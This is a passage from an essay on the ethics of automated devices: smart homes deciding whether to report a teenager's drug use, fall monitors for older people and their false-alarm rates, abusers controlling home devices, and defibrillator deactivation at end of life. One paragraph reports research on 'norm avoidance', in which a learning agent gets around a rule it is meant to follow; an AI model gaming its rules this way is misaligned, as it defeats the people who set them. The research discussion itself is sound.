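3. It merges the rules, so that one party's rule can supply a premise for another's. The maker's rules say that a company registered in Norway does business there, and the law's rules say that such a business must follow the GDPR. Together they produce an argument that neither party's rules produced alone. This makes matters worse, because there are now three options instead of two.
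4. It applies priorities between the parties. The law takes priority over the maker when a device collects users' data. It takes priority over the user if there is a critical danger, but if there is none, the user takes priority over the law. The speaker therefore reports the danger, complies with the GDPR and does not collect recordings without permission.

The third step is sometimes enough. In a variant of the example, a legal permission not to protect users' privacy replaces the GDPR rule. Merging the rules then leaves a single set, and the speaker reports the danger without the need for priorities between the parties.

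If the smart home used the same priorities, it would not call the police. A teenager smoking marijuana in a bedroom does not put many lives at risk, so the family's rules would take priority over the law's, and the parents would deal with it. This is a better answer than the fixed ranking gives, and for a better reason, because the size of the danger now matters. There is also a safeguard against a party gaining priority merely by describing the situation in its own favour. But somebody still has to define what counts as a critical danger, and Liao and colleagues again assume that the priorities are given.

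In a later doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) tries to connect this reasoning to machines that learn. Alcaraz trains a program by rewarding it for completing a task while advisers based on Jiminy judge whether it has broken a rule. The thesis also presents an algorithm that automatically extracts the arguments behind the advisers' decisions, so people would not have to write them all by hand. Its most worrying topic is "norm avoidance", in which a program learns to get around a rule instead of following it. In a home, the program might air the bedroom before the smoke reaches the level it must report. The experiments include several versions of a simulated taxi, a much simpler setting than a family home. The university also has a follow-on project called Dialogue Jiminy.

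### The same case under four ethical theories

A designer could skip the bargaining between parties and give the house a complete ethical theory. In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) object that Jiminy stores values only for particular situations, so it needs more values for each new situation. They propose a standard file format in which a person, family or company can record their ethical theory. They work through the marijuana case under four theories, with the house reasoning on the family's behalf, and add the option of the house speaking only to the teenager.

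Three of the theories lead the house to inform the police. Utilitarianism aims to satisfy as many people's preferences as possible, and by this reasoning the gain in public safety outweighs the harm of a fine or an arrest because the public outnumbers the family. Under the Ten Commandments, only the ban on lying is relevant, and an honest family should not mind the police knowing. Kantian ethics requires a principle that everyone could act on, which rules out reporting crimes only when it suits the person reporting. Only egoism, which puts the family's interests first, leaves the matter to the parents.

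The apparent strong majority for reporting to the police depends mostly on the premises. A duty not to lie doesn't require a family to volunteer information. A Kantian could also describe the principle as "parents deal with their children's minor offences", which everyone could follow without any obvious disaster.

The utilitarian calculation compares the number of people affected without measuring how much each gains or loses. In a town of 50,000, calling the police on a family of four would be worthwhile if each resident gained more than about 1/12,500 of what each family member lost. But the public may gain nothing from a report of one teenager's smoking, in which case the size of the town would make no difference. Another programmer could apply the same theory and get a different answer.

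Rautenbach and Keet see the disagreement between theories as a reason to let people choose their own, but their example of domestic abuse shows that this can do serious harm. A house that reasons on behalf of the whole family may call the police when it detects violence between the parents, while one that reasons on behalf of the abusive husband may protect him by not calling. In practice, a house is likely to reason on behalf of whoever set it up.

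### Should a home report its residents?

There is a good case for automatically calling the emergency services when someone is in immediate danger and cannot get help. If carbon monoxide fills the house while everyone is asleep, or someone collapses and stops responding, the call may save a life, and few people would consider it an invasion of privacy. Violence is a harder case. The victim needs help, but the house would have to monitor sound or video constantly to detect an attack, and it would sometimes mistake a film or a loud argument for one.

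The marijuana case has little in common with these emergencies. The teenager mainly risks her own health, and her parents live in the same house. A police report might stop her from smoking, but she might just as easily start smoking in a park, where nobody would notice if she became ill. The report could also leave her with a criminal record that does her more harm than the drug.

Automatic reporting would also make the law more severe in practice. Liao and colleagues point out that the authorities do not pursue every violation, and ask who would buy a "totalitarian" device that reported them all. Suppose the fine for possession is €300 and the police detect one offence in 300. The average penalty is then €1 per offence. If a software update made sensors report every offence and the police acted on every report, the average would rise to €300 without parliament having voted for a harsher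 law.

Sensors make mistakes. An air sensor measures chemicals, so its readings cannot show whether smoke came from the teenager, a visitor or the neighbour's balcony. Where drug use is rare, even a fairly accurate sensor can produce more false reports than true ones. A parent can clear up a false report by checking on the teenager, but the effects of a police visit are much harder to undo.

Loss of trust would also make the house less safe. The house that detects marijuana also checks for carbon monoxide. A teenager who discovers that a sensor is reporting her drug use can cover it with a plastic bag, and the family then loses its protection against a deadly gas for the sake of catching a minor offence. Similarly, someone whose friend has taken an overdose may hesitate to ask the house to call an ambulance if she thinks it will also call the police.

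A legal duty to report could override these objections, and the published example includes a very broad duty to tell the police about any illegal behaviour. Real duties are usually narrower. In the United States, for example, parents who find marijuana in a bedroom generally don't have to tell the police, though teachers, doctors and some other professionals must report suspected child abuse. It would be odd to hold an air sensor to a stricter standard than the parents. If the law in the example only allowed reporting, none of the example's arguments would require the house to do so. Courts can still order companies to hand over stored data, so a maker that wants to protect its customers should store as little as possible.

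Public opinion may depend on who owns the device. Liao and colleagues cite a poll on the robotics website Robohub about whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, and respondents' answers depended on who owned the robot. By that standard the parents would decide, since they presumably bought the house and its sensors. But the poll was about a drink that someone had requested, and ownership gives people a much weaker claim to secretly monitor someone else who lives there, even their own child.

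By default, the house should not identify marijuana. It can sound the same warning in the room that it would for burnt toast and leave the family to find out the cause. Parents have a stronger claim to know about an eleven-year-old's drug use than a seventeen-year-old's, and some will want drug detection. If they turn it on, the house should notify the teenager that it is on and send any alerts to her and her parents at the same time. It should call the fire brigade or an ambulance by itself when someone's life is in danger, but call the police only when a person in the house asks it to.

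## Monitors in an older person's home, and devices controlled by someone else

A care monitor follows the movements of an older or disabled person and alerts someone else when something seems wrong. Some monitors only detect falls. Others use motion sensors, door contacts, bed mats and smart plugs to learn the person's daily routine and report departures from it. An adult child often buys the monitor, sets it up and holds the account. Unlike the parents of a teenager, a daughter has no authority over her father unless he or a court has given it to her. The account still gives her some power over him, because it can show her when he gets up, whether he opens the fridge and how often he goes to the bathroom.

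Suppose Marta buys such a monitor for her father, who is alone in the flat while she is at work.

### What the monitor decides

A monitor first needs a standard for what counts as abnormal. A fall detector looks for a sudden change in posture, while an activity monitor compares today with a baseline from an earlier period. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues, 2025) studied three English councils, one of which had planned to monitor people for six weeks after they left hospital. Information from the hospitals came late, and installers often could not fit the sensors soon enough to record a baseline. A baseline may also mislead if the person was already ill when it began, or if it mixes up two people. One carer interviewed for *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions* (2026) was mostly happy with a set of sensors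 but had trouble interpreting the data when more than one person was at home. In Marta's flat, the sensors could record her midnight walk to the kitchen as her father's.

The three councils also chose different people to receive the alerts. In one, a monitoring team reviews the activity data and phones the family. In another, the supplier handles urgent alerts and relatives watch the daily patterns. In the third, care workers and council staff watch one system, while relatives and the supplier watch another. A professional team has none of the old quarrels with the resident that relatives may have, but it gives strangers access to private information such as when he sleeps.

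Finally, the monitor needs a rule about what to keep private. A fall alarm only has to report that he may have fallen. A record of his bathroom visits reveals far more, and Marta doesn't need it to help him off the floor. A gradual change in those visits can be an early sign of illness, but it may be better to tell his doctor than his daughter. By default, the monitor should send her the alarms and keep the daily record from her until he agrees to share it.

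### One fall a year

Suppose her father falls once a year. The monitor detects 95 per cent of falls and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other 364 days. Then

false alarms = 364 × 0.01 ≈ 3.6 a year

real alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 a year

share of alarms that are real = 0.95 / (0.95 + 3.64) ≈ 21 per cent

The maker of a fall monitor can truthfully advertise that it correctly identifies 95 per cent of falls and 99 per cent of days without one. But for someone who falls about once a year, only about one alarm in five is real, because days without a fall are far more common. For a man who falls once a month, the same monitor would produce 11.4 real alarms and 3.5 false ones a year, so about three in four would be real.

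The maker can move the threshold for raising an alarm. With two more invented settings, the results for one fall a year are:

| Sensitivity | Falls detected | Ordinary days with a false alarm | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Missed falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 66% | One in about 3 years |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 3.6 | 21% | One in 20 years |
| High | 99% | 5% | 18.2 | 5% | One in 100 years |

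Raising the sensitivity from low to medium adds about 13 false alarms for each extra fall detected, and raising it from medium to high adds 364. Medium is better than low if missing a fall is more than 13 times as bad as a false alarm, and high is better than medium only if it is more than 364 times as bad. A missed fall may do no harm to a man who can get up by himself, but if he can't, hours on the floor can lead to dehydration, hypothermia and pressure injuries, as Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain in *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*. The right threshold depends on how well he can get up and how soon somebody would find him, which the manufacturer can't take into account when choosing a factory setting.

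The high setting suits the maker, because a missed fall may lead to a lawsuit and a false alarm only to a complaint. It also suits Marta at first, because she worries mostly about a fall that nobody notices. The false alarms mostly burden her father. Phone calls wake him from naps, and neighbours let themselves in to check on him. Marta's benefit may not last. Khanna and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which carers lose trust in a system that is often wrong. If Marta comes to ignore one alarm in three, her father will get help for only 66 per cent of falls, which is less than he would get on the low setting if she answered every alarm.

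A monitor can avoid much of this by speaking to the resident first. If it asks "Are you all right?" and he cancels nine in ten of the false alarms, then at the medium setting Marta gets about one false alarm every three years, and 72 per cent of her alarms are real. He is still interrupted as often as before. He might also cancel a real alarm out of pride, or fail to understand the question if he has dementia. Refusing help out of pride is his choice to make, but a resident who can't follow the question needs a monitor that calls someone without waiting for an answer.

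### Falls outside the laboratory

Real monitors do worse than the invented one. Khanna and colleagues found thirteen studies of fall technology for people with dementia, but six had tested only healthy adults, who mostly acted out the falls. Two of those six reported 100 per cent accuracy. But healthy adults acting out a fall know it is coming and have normal reflexes. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* that detectors trained on recorded data perform notably worse in live use, and that soft falls are particularly difficult to detect.

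The best recent field evidence on automatic fall detection comes from a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, fitted depth cameras to the ceilings of residents' rooms for 22 to 63 days. The system represents a person as 18 body points and uses the movement of those points to detect falls, without sending images elsewhere for analysis. Two researchers reviewed all the recordings and counted 74 falls among six residents. The system detected 39 of them, or 53 per cent, and 45 per cent of its alarms were for real falls. Staff recorded only 21 of the falls, though they raised no false alarms.

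Even a mediocre detector found nearly twice as many falls as a specialised care home did by its usual methods. Detection improved after an update partway through the study, from 16 of 40 falls to 23 of 34. But false alarms also rose, from about one every eight days to one every four or five, which suggests that some of the improvement came from a lower threshold for raising an alarm. The two phases involved different residents, so this is uncertain.

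These residents fell once every three and a half days on average, which makes an alarm much more likely to be real. At the same rate of false alarms, Marta's father would set off about 66 a year, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since parkinsonian movement could cause false alarms. However, a wearable system for people with multiple sclerosis had a similar problem. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* reports that it detected 92 per cent of falls but raised 0.65 false alarms a day, which comes to more than 230 a year.

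It is less clear that detection makes people safer. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (2025), a review of studies in hospitals and long-term care, found no confirmation that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. This is unsurprising, because a detector helps only after someone has fallen, by shortening the wait for help. In a small Turkish trial that Khanna and colleagues describe, staff responded promptly to the one fall in the group with radar sensors, but discovered the two falls in the other group only afterwards. Three falls are too few to prove much, but time spent on the floor is the right outcome to measure.

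### What residents and carers think

Residents are often more positive about monitors than critics of surveillance expect. For *The Lived Experience of Older Adults with Monitoring Technologies* (2026), Johnson, Chen and colleagues interviewed eight residents of two American care facilities, four of whom had dementia. All had lived for 9 to 12 months with a radar sensor in the ceiling and a pendant that detects falls. Several felt safer and more confident that they could stay where they were. One, Eliza, was sorry to lose the sensor when the study ended. The residents preferred the ceiling sensor to anything they had to press or reset.

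They were more doubtful about whether anyone would be able to respond to the sensor's alarms. Anna thought the nurses could not cope with another source of alarms. Murray said he would "have to have a human" come and help. A better sensor would record falls more accurately, but it would not help the person who fell if nobody was free to respond.

Some of the approval should be treated with caution. The residents had agreed to take part in a trial, and a few said they wanted to help with the research. A woman called Stacy first said of the technology, "It has no heart. It's always looking at you." After further prompting, she said it was there for a good reason. Johnson and colleagues present this as a shift from discomfort to pragmatism, but she may also have been saying what she thought the interviewer wanted to hear. In *Digital alarm system with safety sensor and camera in special housing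 facilities* (2026), a Swedish study, 17 residents aged 67 to 98 similarly felt secure but worried about privacy, and wanted more control over the system.

All the carers interviewed for *Dementia family carers' needs and wants* feared falls and other emergencies. Many phoned often to check, which could make the person with dementia feel patronised. Carers who had used cameras with two-way sound found them very useful, because a few seconds' look gave them peace of mind, but others thought cameras too invasive. A quiet sensor may well bother a parent less than four phone calls a day, but the parent should be the judge of that, and researchers hear from carers much more often than from the people being monitored. Wherton and colleagues interviewed 16 family carers and only three people who lived with the sensors, mostly because the others lacked the capacity to consent to an interview.

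### Consent, risk and reassurance

People who cannot consent to a half-hour conversation about a sensor may also have been unable to consent to the sensor. In two of the three English councils, between a third and a half of users had dementia or a related impairment. When someone can't decide, a relative usually has to, and the relative is often the person who wants the reassurance. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, the relative must decide in the person's best interests, rather than for the relative's own peace of mind, and consider whether something less restrictive would do.

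Johnson and colleagues followed an interview procedure that would also work for monitors. They judged whether each resident could consent, and asked a relative or legal representative where necessary. They then talked to residents when they were alert, watched for signs that they were still willing, and stopped if anyone became distressed. With a monitor, a relative's signature would allow the monitoring to start, but the resident's distress could end it. If a man with dementia hangs a towel over the sensor every morning, his family should treat that as a refusal, not a technical fault. Consent that he gave while he was well carries some weight, but he could not have known then how it would feel to be watched.

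A person who understands the danger may also choose to live with it. The same Act says that an unwise decision does not show that someone lacks capacity. Robert Perske called this the dignity of risk in 1972. Writing about people with intellectual disabilities, he argued that protecting a person from every danger also deprives him of much of ordinary life. Monitors can support this freedom by allowing a frail man to stay at home alone, but they can also reduce it if his daughter sees that he goes out in the snow and starts ringing him about it. Khanna and colleagues cite a study that credits the technology in a small Australian dementia home with supporting residents' choices and dignity of risk. But only two of the fourteen people interviewed had dementia, and the rest were relatives and staff.

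The family has a real claim to reassurance, since a daughter who worries all day may have to give up her job. But the monitor gives her less information than she may think. If her father falls once a year, the chance that he falls on a given day is 1 in 365. When a detector that catches 53 per cent of falls stays silent all day, the chance that he has fallen unnoticed is still about 1 in 770. Marta's comfort comes mainly from the rarity of falls, which were just as rare before she bought anything. Her worry is a good reason to ask him to accept a monitor, and perhaps a reason for him to agree, but it does not entitle her to install one after he has refused. She could offer a pendant that he presses himself, or a phone call at an hour he chooses.

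### When the account holder is an abuser

Marta means well, but the system would work the same way for someone who didn't. In 2018, Nellie Bowles of the New York Times interviewed more than 30 people for *Thermostats, Locks and Lights*, including victims of domestic abuse, their lawyers and shelter workers. One woman's air-conditioner switched itself off. Another found that her front door code changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. Partners or former partners were operating the devices from their phones, sometimes after they had moved out. The head of a Californian support programme said that some of her clients had been placed under psychiatric observation after this kind of abuse. In the same year, an English court jailed a man for stalking his estranged wife after hearing that he had listened to her through a wall-mounted tablet that controlled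 the heating and lights.

These cases show that such abuse happens and what it is like, but not how common it is. *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), a study by Freed and colleagues with 89 participants, explains why ordinary security fails to prevent abusers from using technology against their partners. Many of the attackers needed no technical skill, because they had a valid password and used the normal controls. Strong encryption keeps out strangers, but it does not stop someone the software treats as an authorized user.

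The person who controls a home's devices is often whoever installed them. In *Who's In Control?* (2019), Geeng and Roesner interviewed 18 people who lived in shared smart homes and found that the installer had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and repairing the devices. In most families this is convenient, but if a couple's relationship turns violent, the installer knows how everything works, while the other partner may not even know which app controls the heating.

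Ethical guidelines have been slow to deal with this. In *eFRIEND* (2014), Jones, Hara and Augusto complained, much as Brey had, that earlier work tended to assume a single main user. They distinguish primary users, such as a person who needs care, from secondary users, such as relatives and professionals, and want users to be able to control monitoring and override the system. This helps Marta's father, who is clearly the primary user of his own fall monitor. It helps less with a couple, since both partners live with the thermostat and each can claim control of it.

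### Sharing, seeing and leaving

One remedy is shared administration, in which every adult who lives in the home has equal control of the account. A partner can then see the cameras, change the lock codes and restore the heating. But an abuser who still lives there has equal control too, and may bully his partner into handing over her phone. The system also has to prevent either partner from removing the other. Makers should still offer shared administration by default, because it is better than sole control for the person who currently has none, and for most couples it takes only a few minutes at installation.

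Visible logs help when someone does not know why the heating went off. In 2020, a group at IBM included this idea in five design principles against domestic abuse, arguing that timely notifications should make it obvious who did what and when. A line on the thermostat such as "Lowered to 12 °C from Daniel's phone, 02:14" would make it much harder to persuade a woman that she is imagining things, and it would give her evidence for a court. But an abuser can also use a detailed log to see when she opened the front door, so the log should record commands sent from elsewhere but not the movements of people in the house. A care monitor could similarly show Marta's father each time she opened his activity record.

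People also need time and help to make use of what they can see. Seymour tested a privacy tool called Aretha in three households for six weeks. It showed where each device sent data, taught residents about it and let them block the traffic. The households began to discuss privacy together and to ask why companies needed the data. The blocking feature did not meet their needs, but it prompted them to look for controls of their own. The sample was very small, and neither the tool nor the study was designed for people living in fear of a partner.

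A resident who no longer wants someone else to control a device should be able to leave the shared account or disconnect the device from it. For a thermostat, a reset button on the wall would be enough, provided the heating can then be controlled by hand. Makers often tie a device to its first account so that a thief can't use it, and a reset weakens that protection. This matters for a camera by the front door but hardly for a thermostat, which burglars rarely take. Locks need more care, because a reset that anyone can perform would let an abuser lock his partner out. The maker could require proof that the person resetting the lock lives at the address.

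Makers of home devices could follow the example of existing laws on phones and cars. The Safe Connections Act of 2022 requires American phone companies to separate a survivor's line from an abuser's contract within two business days of a valid request. California adopted a similar rule for remote access to cars in 2024. A device maker that did the same would sometimes cut off an innocent person because of a false claim. He would lose the ability to adjust a thermostat in a home he may have left, but that harm is small compared with leaving a woman unable to keep her bedroom warm. The more serious danger is that an abuser notices when he loses access and may respond with violence, so the survivor should decide when to cut him off, preferably with advice from a support service. The maker should also keep the old log so that a reset doesn't destroy her evidence.

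The same button creates a problem for care. A man with dementia might disconnect his fall monitor by accident or while confused, then fall and get no help. The monitor could alert his daughter when it is disconnected, without giving a reason, so that she can visit and ask. This would preserve most of the monitor's benefit. Removing the button would preserve slightly more, but every resident would lose a way to escape the account holder's control, and the maker cannot tell from a login whether that person means well.

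### Respect as a design standard

William Seymour has proposed that designers ask whether a device treats people with respect. In *Re-Thinking Smartness* (2020), an Oxford doctoral thesis on smart homes, Seymour objects that residents now share their homes with companies that collect data for profit. Seymour, Binns and colleagues develop the proposal in *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (2022). A device has no attitudes, so they understand respect as a way of acting, which designers can build in or leave out. They argue that fairness and privacy do not cover everything that matters. A monitor could be equally accurate for every group and keep its data secure, but still humiliate the man who lives with it.

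They draw on several accounts of respect. Kantian respect means treating people as ends in themselves, and so not overriding their choices, even ones that seem mistaken. Care respect, which they take from the philosopher Robin Dillon, means responding to the needs of a particular person with a particular history. A third account holds that respect means leaving people free to manage their own surroundings. On this account, someone who takes a blind man's arm without asking may be considerate yet disrespectful. A device that infers when to help makes the same mistake if it treats needing help as wanting it. Some people who would benefit from large type, for instance, avoid a setting labelled "for the visually impaired".

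For Marta's monitor, respect is another reason to speak to her father first and let him decide what to share. The set-up screen would also not describe him as a "fall risk", and the company would not use his bathroom visits to sell him anything. Seymour and colleagues also consider how people treat each other through a system, the part of their proposal most relevant to domestic abuse. A designer who asked how one partner could use a lock to humiliate the other would probably notice the missing log and the missing exit before the product went on sale.

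An important weakness of the proposal is that it does not rank the different kinds of respect when they conflict. Seymour and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that stops its user from setting a dangerously low temperature, which he might do to save money. Kantian respect favours letting him do it, while care respect may favour stopping him. They are right that naming the conflict helps designers weigh the decision, but the designer still makes it. Seymour's earlier prototype of a "respectful Alexa", which puts its users' needs before those of its maker, has a related gap. The user may be an abuser, and a device that puts the account holder first would then help him.

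Both problems become easier if devices give priority to the people at home. If Marta's father turns the heating down to 12 °C himself, the thermostat should warn him, offer a safer setting and then make the change, as long as he understands the danger. It should not carry out the same command from a phone outside the home until somebody at home agrees.

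## Implanted defibrillators and automated insulin pumps

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small device under the skin of the chest that stops dangerous heart rhythms with an electric shock. An automated insulin pump adjusts insulin delivery around the clock for a person with diabetes. Patients agree to have these devices, which usually affect only their own bodies, so the conflicts between owner and resident in a shared home mostly don't arise. But someone else often chooses the settings, and the patient may not know there was a choice.

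### How a defibrillator decides to shock

An ICD measures the heart rate from electrical signals it picks up through a wire. Doctors programme it with one or more rate zones. If the heart rate stays in a zone for long enough, the device checks whether the fast rhythm starts in the heart's lower chambers, where it can kill within minutes, or in the upper ones, where it is usually less dangerous. *Deactivation of an implantable cardioverter defibrillator*, a BNSSG ICB procedure for NHS staff in the Bristol area, describes how the device treats some fast rhythms by first pacing the heart with small, rapid pulses, then delivering a shock if they fail. The device does all this without the patient's input. Patients often compare the shock to a horse's kick in the chest.

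As with a fall monitor, a lower threshold catches more emergencies but causes more false alarms. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review led from the Barts Heart Centre in London, explains that hospitals have raised the heart rates that trigger treatment and lengthened detection times to prevent needless shocks. Barts programmes devices to shock from 200 beats a minute. The hospital's 2020 check of 849 patients found no missed dangerous rhythms, but it has since identified six patients who died unexpectedly without the shocks they needed.

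Needless shocks also do harm. Randomised trials have shown that restricting treatment to the most severe rhythms substantially lowers mortality. Yet Saleh, Arnold and colleagues found in *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming* that 68.7 per cent of 1,815 European devices implanted between 2018 and 2022 lacked the restrictive settings that guidelines recommend.

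All these settings help the device recognise a deadly rhythm, but they cannot tell it whether the patient still wants to be saved. Suppose *p* is the probability that a shock will save her life, *b* is the value to her of being saved, and *c* is the harm of the shock. The device should shock when

*p* × *b* > *c*

Suppose the benefit of saving a patient, *b*, is 1,000 and the harm of a shock, *c*, is 50. The shock is then justified if its chance of saving her, *p*, is above 5 per cent. If she is dying of cancer and *b* has fallen to 20, *p* would have to exceed 2.5, which is impossible for a probability. A real ICD does not do this calculation, but it is programmed on the assumption that *b* is large. An ICD can therefore identify a dying patient's heart rhythm correctly and still be wrong to shock her.

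### Shocks in the last days of life

An implanted defibrillator (ICD) can deliver shocks until someone turns that function off. In the largest recent record of how often this happens, *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life*, al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,606 ICD patients of a hospital in Leiden who died between 2006 and 2022. Staff had turned off shocks for 42 per cent of them before death. The yearly share rose from 7 per cent in 2006 to 59 per cent in 2022, but barely grew after 2015. A third of the deactivations took place on the last day of life.

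It would be unreasonable to expect the figure to reach 100 per cent. Of the 935 patients who died with shocks on, 139 died suddenly, when an active device was probably their best hope, and the cause of another 150 deaths is unknown. The other 646, 40 per cent of the whole group, died of heart failure, cancer, infection or another identified condition, and some of them may have wanted to keep their shocks on.

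The Leiden counts imply that staff switched off shocks for 59 per cent of patients who died of cancer and 45 per cent of those who died of heart failure. Al Jaff and colleagues point out that cancer usually has a more predictable final phase, while people with heart failure go in and out of hospital and often recover for a time. In Tokyo, Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2020), in *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure*, found deactivation in only 12 of 51 patients who died of heart failure.

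It is harder to find out how many dying people receive shocks, because hospitals rarely read a device's memory after death. Sweden requires the removal of every implanted defibrillator after death, which made a study of 130 devices possible. Gerstenfeld's *Are Implanted Defibrillator Therapies Deactivated at End of Life?* summarises the results, which were published in 2014. About half the patients had do-not-resuscitate orders, but half of those patients had devices that could still deliver shocks an hour before death. Six patients with such orders received an average of 5.6 shocks each.

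*Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* reports a lower figure from newer Dutch data, with 9 per cent of patients receiving shocks in their last month. The difference may be partly real, since most of the Swedish patients had already survived a dangerous rhythm and were more likely to have another. Among the Dutch patients, 35 per cent had discussed deactivation and 42 per cent had their device deactivated. Either some conversations went unrecorded, or staff switched off some devices without consulting the patient.

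### What professional guidance asks for

NHS Highland's *Cardiac devices guidelines*, which the Scottish health board last reviewed in March 2026, recommend that doctors discuss deactivation before implanting the device, when it needs replacing and when the patient's health declines. A do-not-resuscitate order should prompt the conversation, but deactivation remains a separate decision. In the United States, a 2017 guideline from the main heart associations gives its strongest class of recommendation to informing patients about deactivation, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

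Switching shocks off is easy and painless. A trained member of staff does it in person with a programming device. The pacemaker function keeps working, and staff can restore the shocks if the patient changes her mind. In an emergency they can instead tape a magnet over the device, but NHS Highland warns that this may be unreliable and that some models resume shocks after eight hours. Deactivation does not itself cause death. Leaving shocks on can cause pain, and *The discontinuation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator shock therapies*, the British Heart Rhythm Society's guideline, warns that it may also delay a natural death that the patient would have preferred.

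al Jaff and colleagues cite a European study in which only a quarter of patients knew, when their defibrillator was implanted, that it could later be deactivated. *‘You can’t start a car when there’s no petrol left’*, a British interview study, reports that patients and clinicians support discussing deactivation in advance, but that these discussions do not routinely happen. This puts pressure on relatives, who make more than half of deactivation requests.

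Guidelines seem to change behaviour for a while. In Leiden, deactivation rose by 10 per cent in the year after the *EHRA Expert Consensus Statement on the management of cardiovascular implantable electronic devices* appeared in 2010, and by a further 11 per cent with the Dutch guideline of 2013. Rates were rising anyway, so the guidelines may not explain the whole increase. The rate has since stalled, probably because the remaining problem is organisational. The cardiologist who implanted the device may not be treating the patient's cancer, and her family doctor may not know that she has an ICD.

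### The device as a moral proxy

The philosopher Jason Millar uses the ICD to argue that designers can wrong patients without intending to. In his *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (2016), an invented patient called Jane has had an ICD for almost ten years, and it has saved her twice. She is now dying of pancreatic cancer and asks her physician to switch off the shocks. He refuses because he thinks this would amount to helping her commit suicide.

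In medicine, a moral proxy is someone who makes decisions on a patient's behalf. A good proxy tries to convey what the patient would want, not his own preferences. Doctors once assumed this role and often decided what was best without consulting the patient, but medical ethics now rejects that as paternalism. An active ICD carries out a decision to resuscitate Jane, so Millar treats it as a proxy too, acting for whoever chose its settings. If the designer or physician uses those settings to answer a deeply personal question without consulting her, that is the same paternalism. Millar later extends this reasoning to self-driving cars.

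Millar says the comparison is purely practical, a way to help engineers notice when a seemingly technical decision is also a moral one. His argument does not depend on the device having a mind, so it is compatible with van de Poel's view that people, not devices, answer for what devices do. Millar also accepts that experts can make some decisions alone. Once a patient has consented to intensive care, for example, a nurse can choose among many drugs without asking each time. He objects to experts deciding alone in what he calls hard cases, in which reasonable people weigh the options differently and no answer is objectively best.

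Comparing an ICD to a proxy is useful partly because the ICD is such a poor one. A sister who agreed to speak for Jane would have heard about the cancer and asked her what she wanted now. The ICD still uses a setting chosen ten years ago, when Jane wanted to live as long as possible. The setting was not paternalistic at first, since she had agreed to it for good reasons. It became paternalistic when her wishes changed and her physician refused to change the setting.

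His refusal would also conflict with current guidance. *Multidisciplinary Approach to Ventricular Arrhythmias in the CICU*, a 2026 review, explains that guidelines treat deactivation as the withdrawal of a burdensome treatment, ethically and legally distinct from assisted suicide. Gerstenfeld reports that, under the American Heart Rhythm Society's consensus statement, a physician who still objects should find a colleague who will deactivate the device.

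### Millar's evaluation tool

Millar drafts a twelve-part form to help designers find such problems before a product reaches patients. The designer states the form's purpose and the relevant principles from a code of ethics for robotics, then describes the device and tells the story of one user. She identifies the feature that causes the problem, her own reasons for limiting the user's choice, the possible harms and benefits to the user, and the interests of other people. Next she asks how a human in the device's place, such as a nurse or carer, would be expected to behave. She then considers four possible designs and any technical limits, and records which designs are acceptable and why.

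Here are the four designs, with what each would mean for Jane:

| Design | Information for the user | Who decides | In Jane's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Minimal | Designers, experts or policymakers | She may first learn about the setting from a shock |
| (b) | Detailed | Designers, experts or policymakers | She understands the setting, but her physician can refuse to change it |
| (c) | Detailed | The user, in consultation with experts | She decides after talking to the clinic |
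| (d) | Detailed | The user alone | She can switch the shocks off at home |

The principle for choosing among them is proportionality. The greater the possible harm to the user, the more closely the designer must examine the feature and the more protection she must build in, though there is no formula for this. Millar fills in the form only for an imaginary care robot that refuses to bring more alcohol to Mia, an alcoholic recovering at home from a fall. He accepts (c) or (d), because a home carer would normally advise Mia without controlling how much she drinks. He never completes the form for the ICD, but designs (a) and (b) would clearly fail Jane. He names her case as an example of the most harmful failures, which deserve the most scrutiny.

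The burden of asking has been worked out in less detail than what it is weighed against. Millar reports that the most common objection to his work is that it demands too much of designers. He answers that new kinds of machine create new duties, and that ethicists could write standard procedures for common problems, such as off switches on implants, and spend their own time on the hardest cases. This answer is sensible, but he acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the tool in a real design process.

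Asking can also burden the patient, and Mia's form has no entry for that. Horvitz's rule for software assistants handles this better because it counts the burden of every question. If talking about deactivation causes a patient 1 unit of distress, dying with shocks causes 50, and 9 per cent of patients would otherwise be shocked, then the shocks cause an average of 4.5 units per patient. The conversation is therefore worthwhile if it prevents more than about 22 per cent of those cases. The distress values are invented, but someone who thinks the conversation is too upsetting to have must believe either that it rarely works or that the shocks are not so bad.

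### Patients who don't want to choose

Some patients would rather not discuss their death with the person fitting a device meant to prevent it. In the European study that al Jaff and colleagues cite, patients thought the best time for the discussion was when their health had got much worse, and the second best was before implantation. A short mention before implantation and a fuller conversation later would suit both preferences. Gerstenfeld thinks patients may even find it reassuring to hear that the device can be turned off.

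A patient who does not want to decide can name someone to decide for her. This respects her autonomy, whereas assuming from her silence that she wants to be shocked does not. No single answer would suit every patient. In one study, about 40 per cent of patients said their religious beliefs mattered to the decision.

Doctors have an obvious opportunity to ask again when the device is replaced, since the patient has to consent to a procedure. In Leiden, 173 patients, or 11 per cent, had a replacement in the last year of their lives. Doctors could not have known that all of them would die so soon, but by asking at that point they would have reached many people who needed the conversation.

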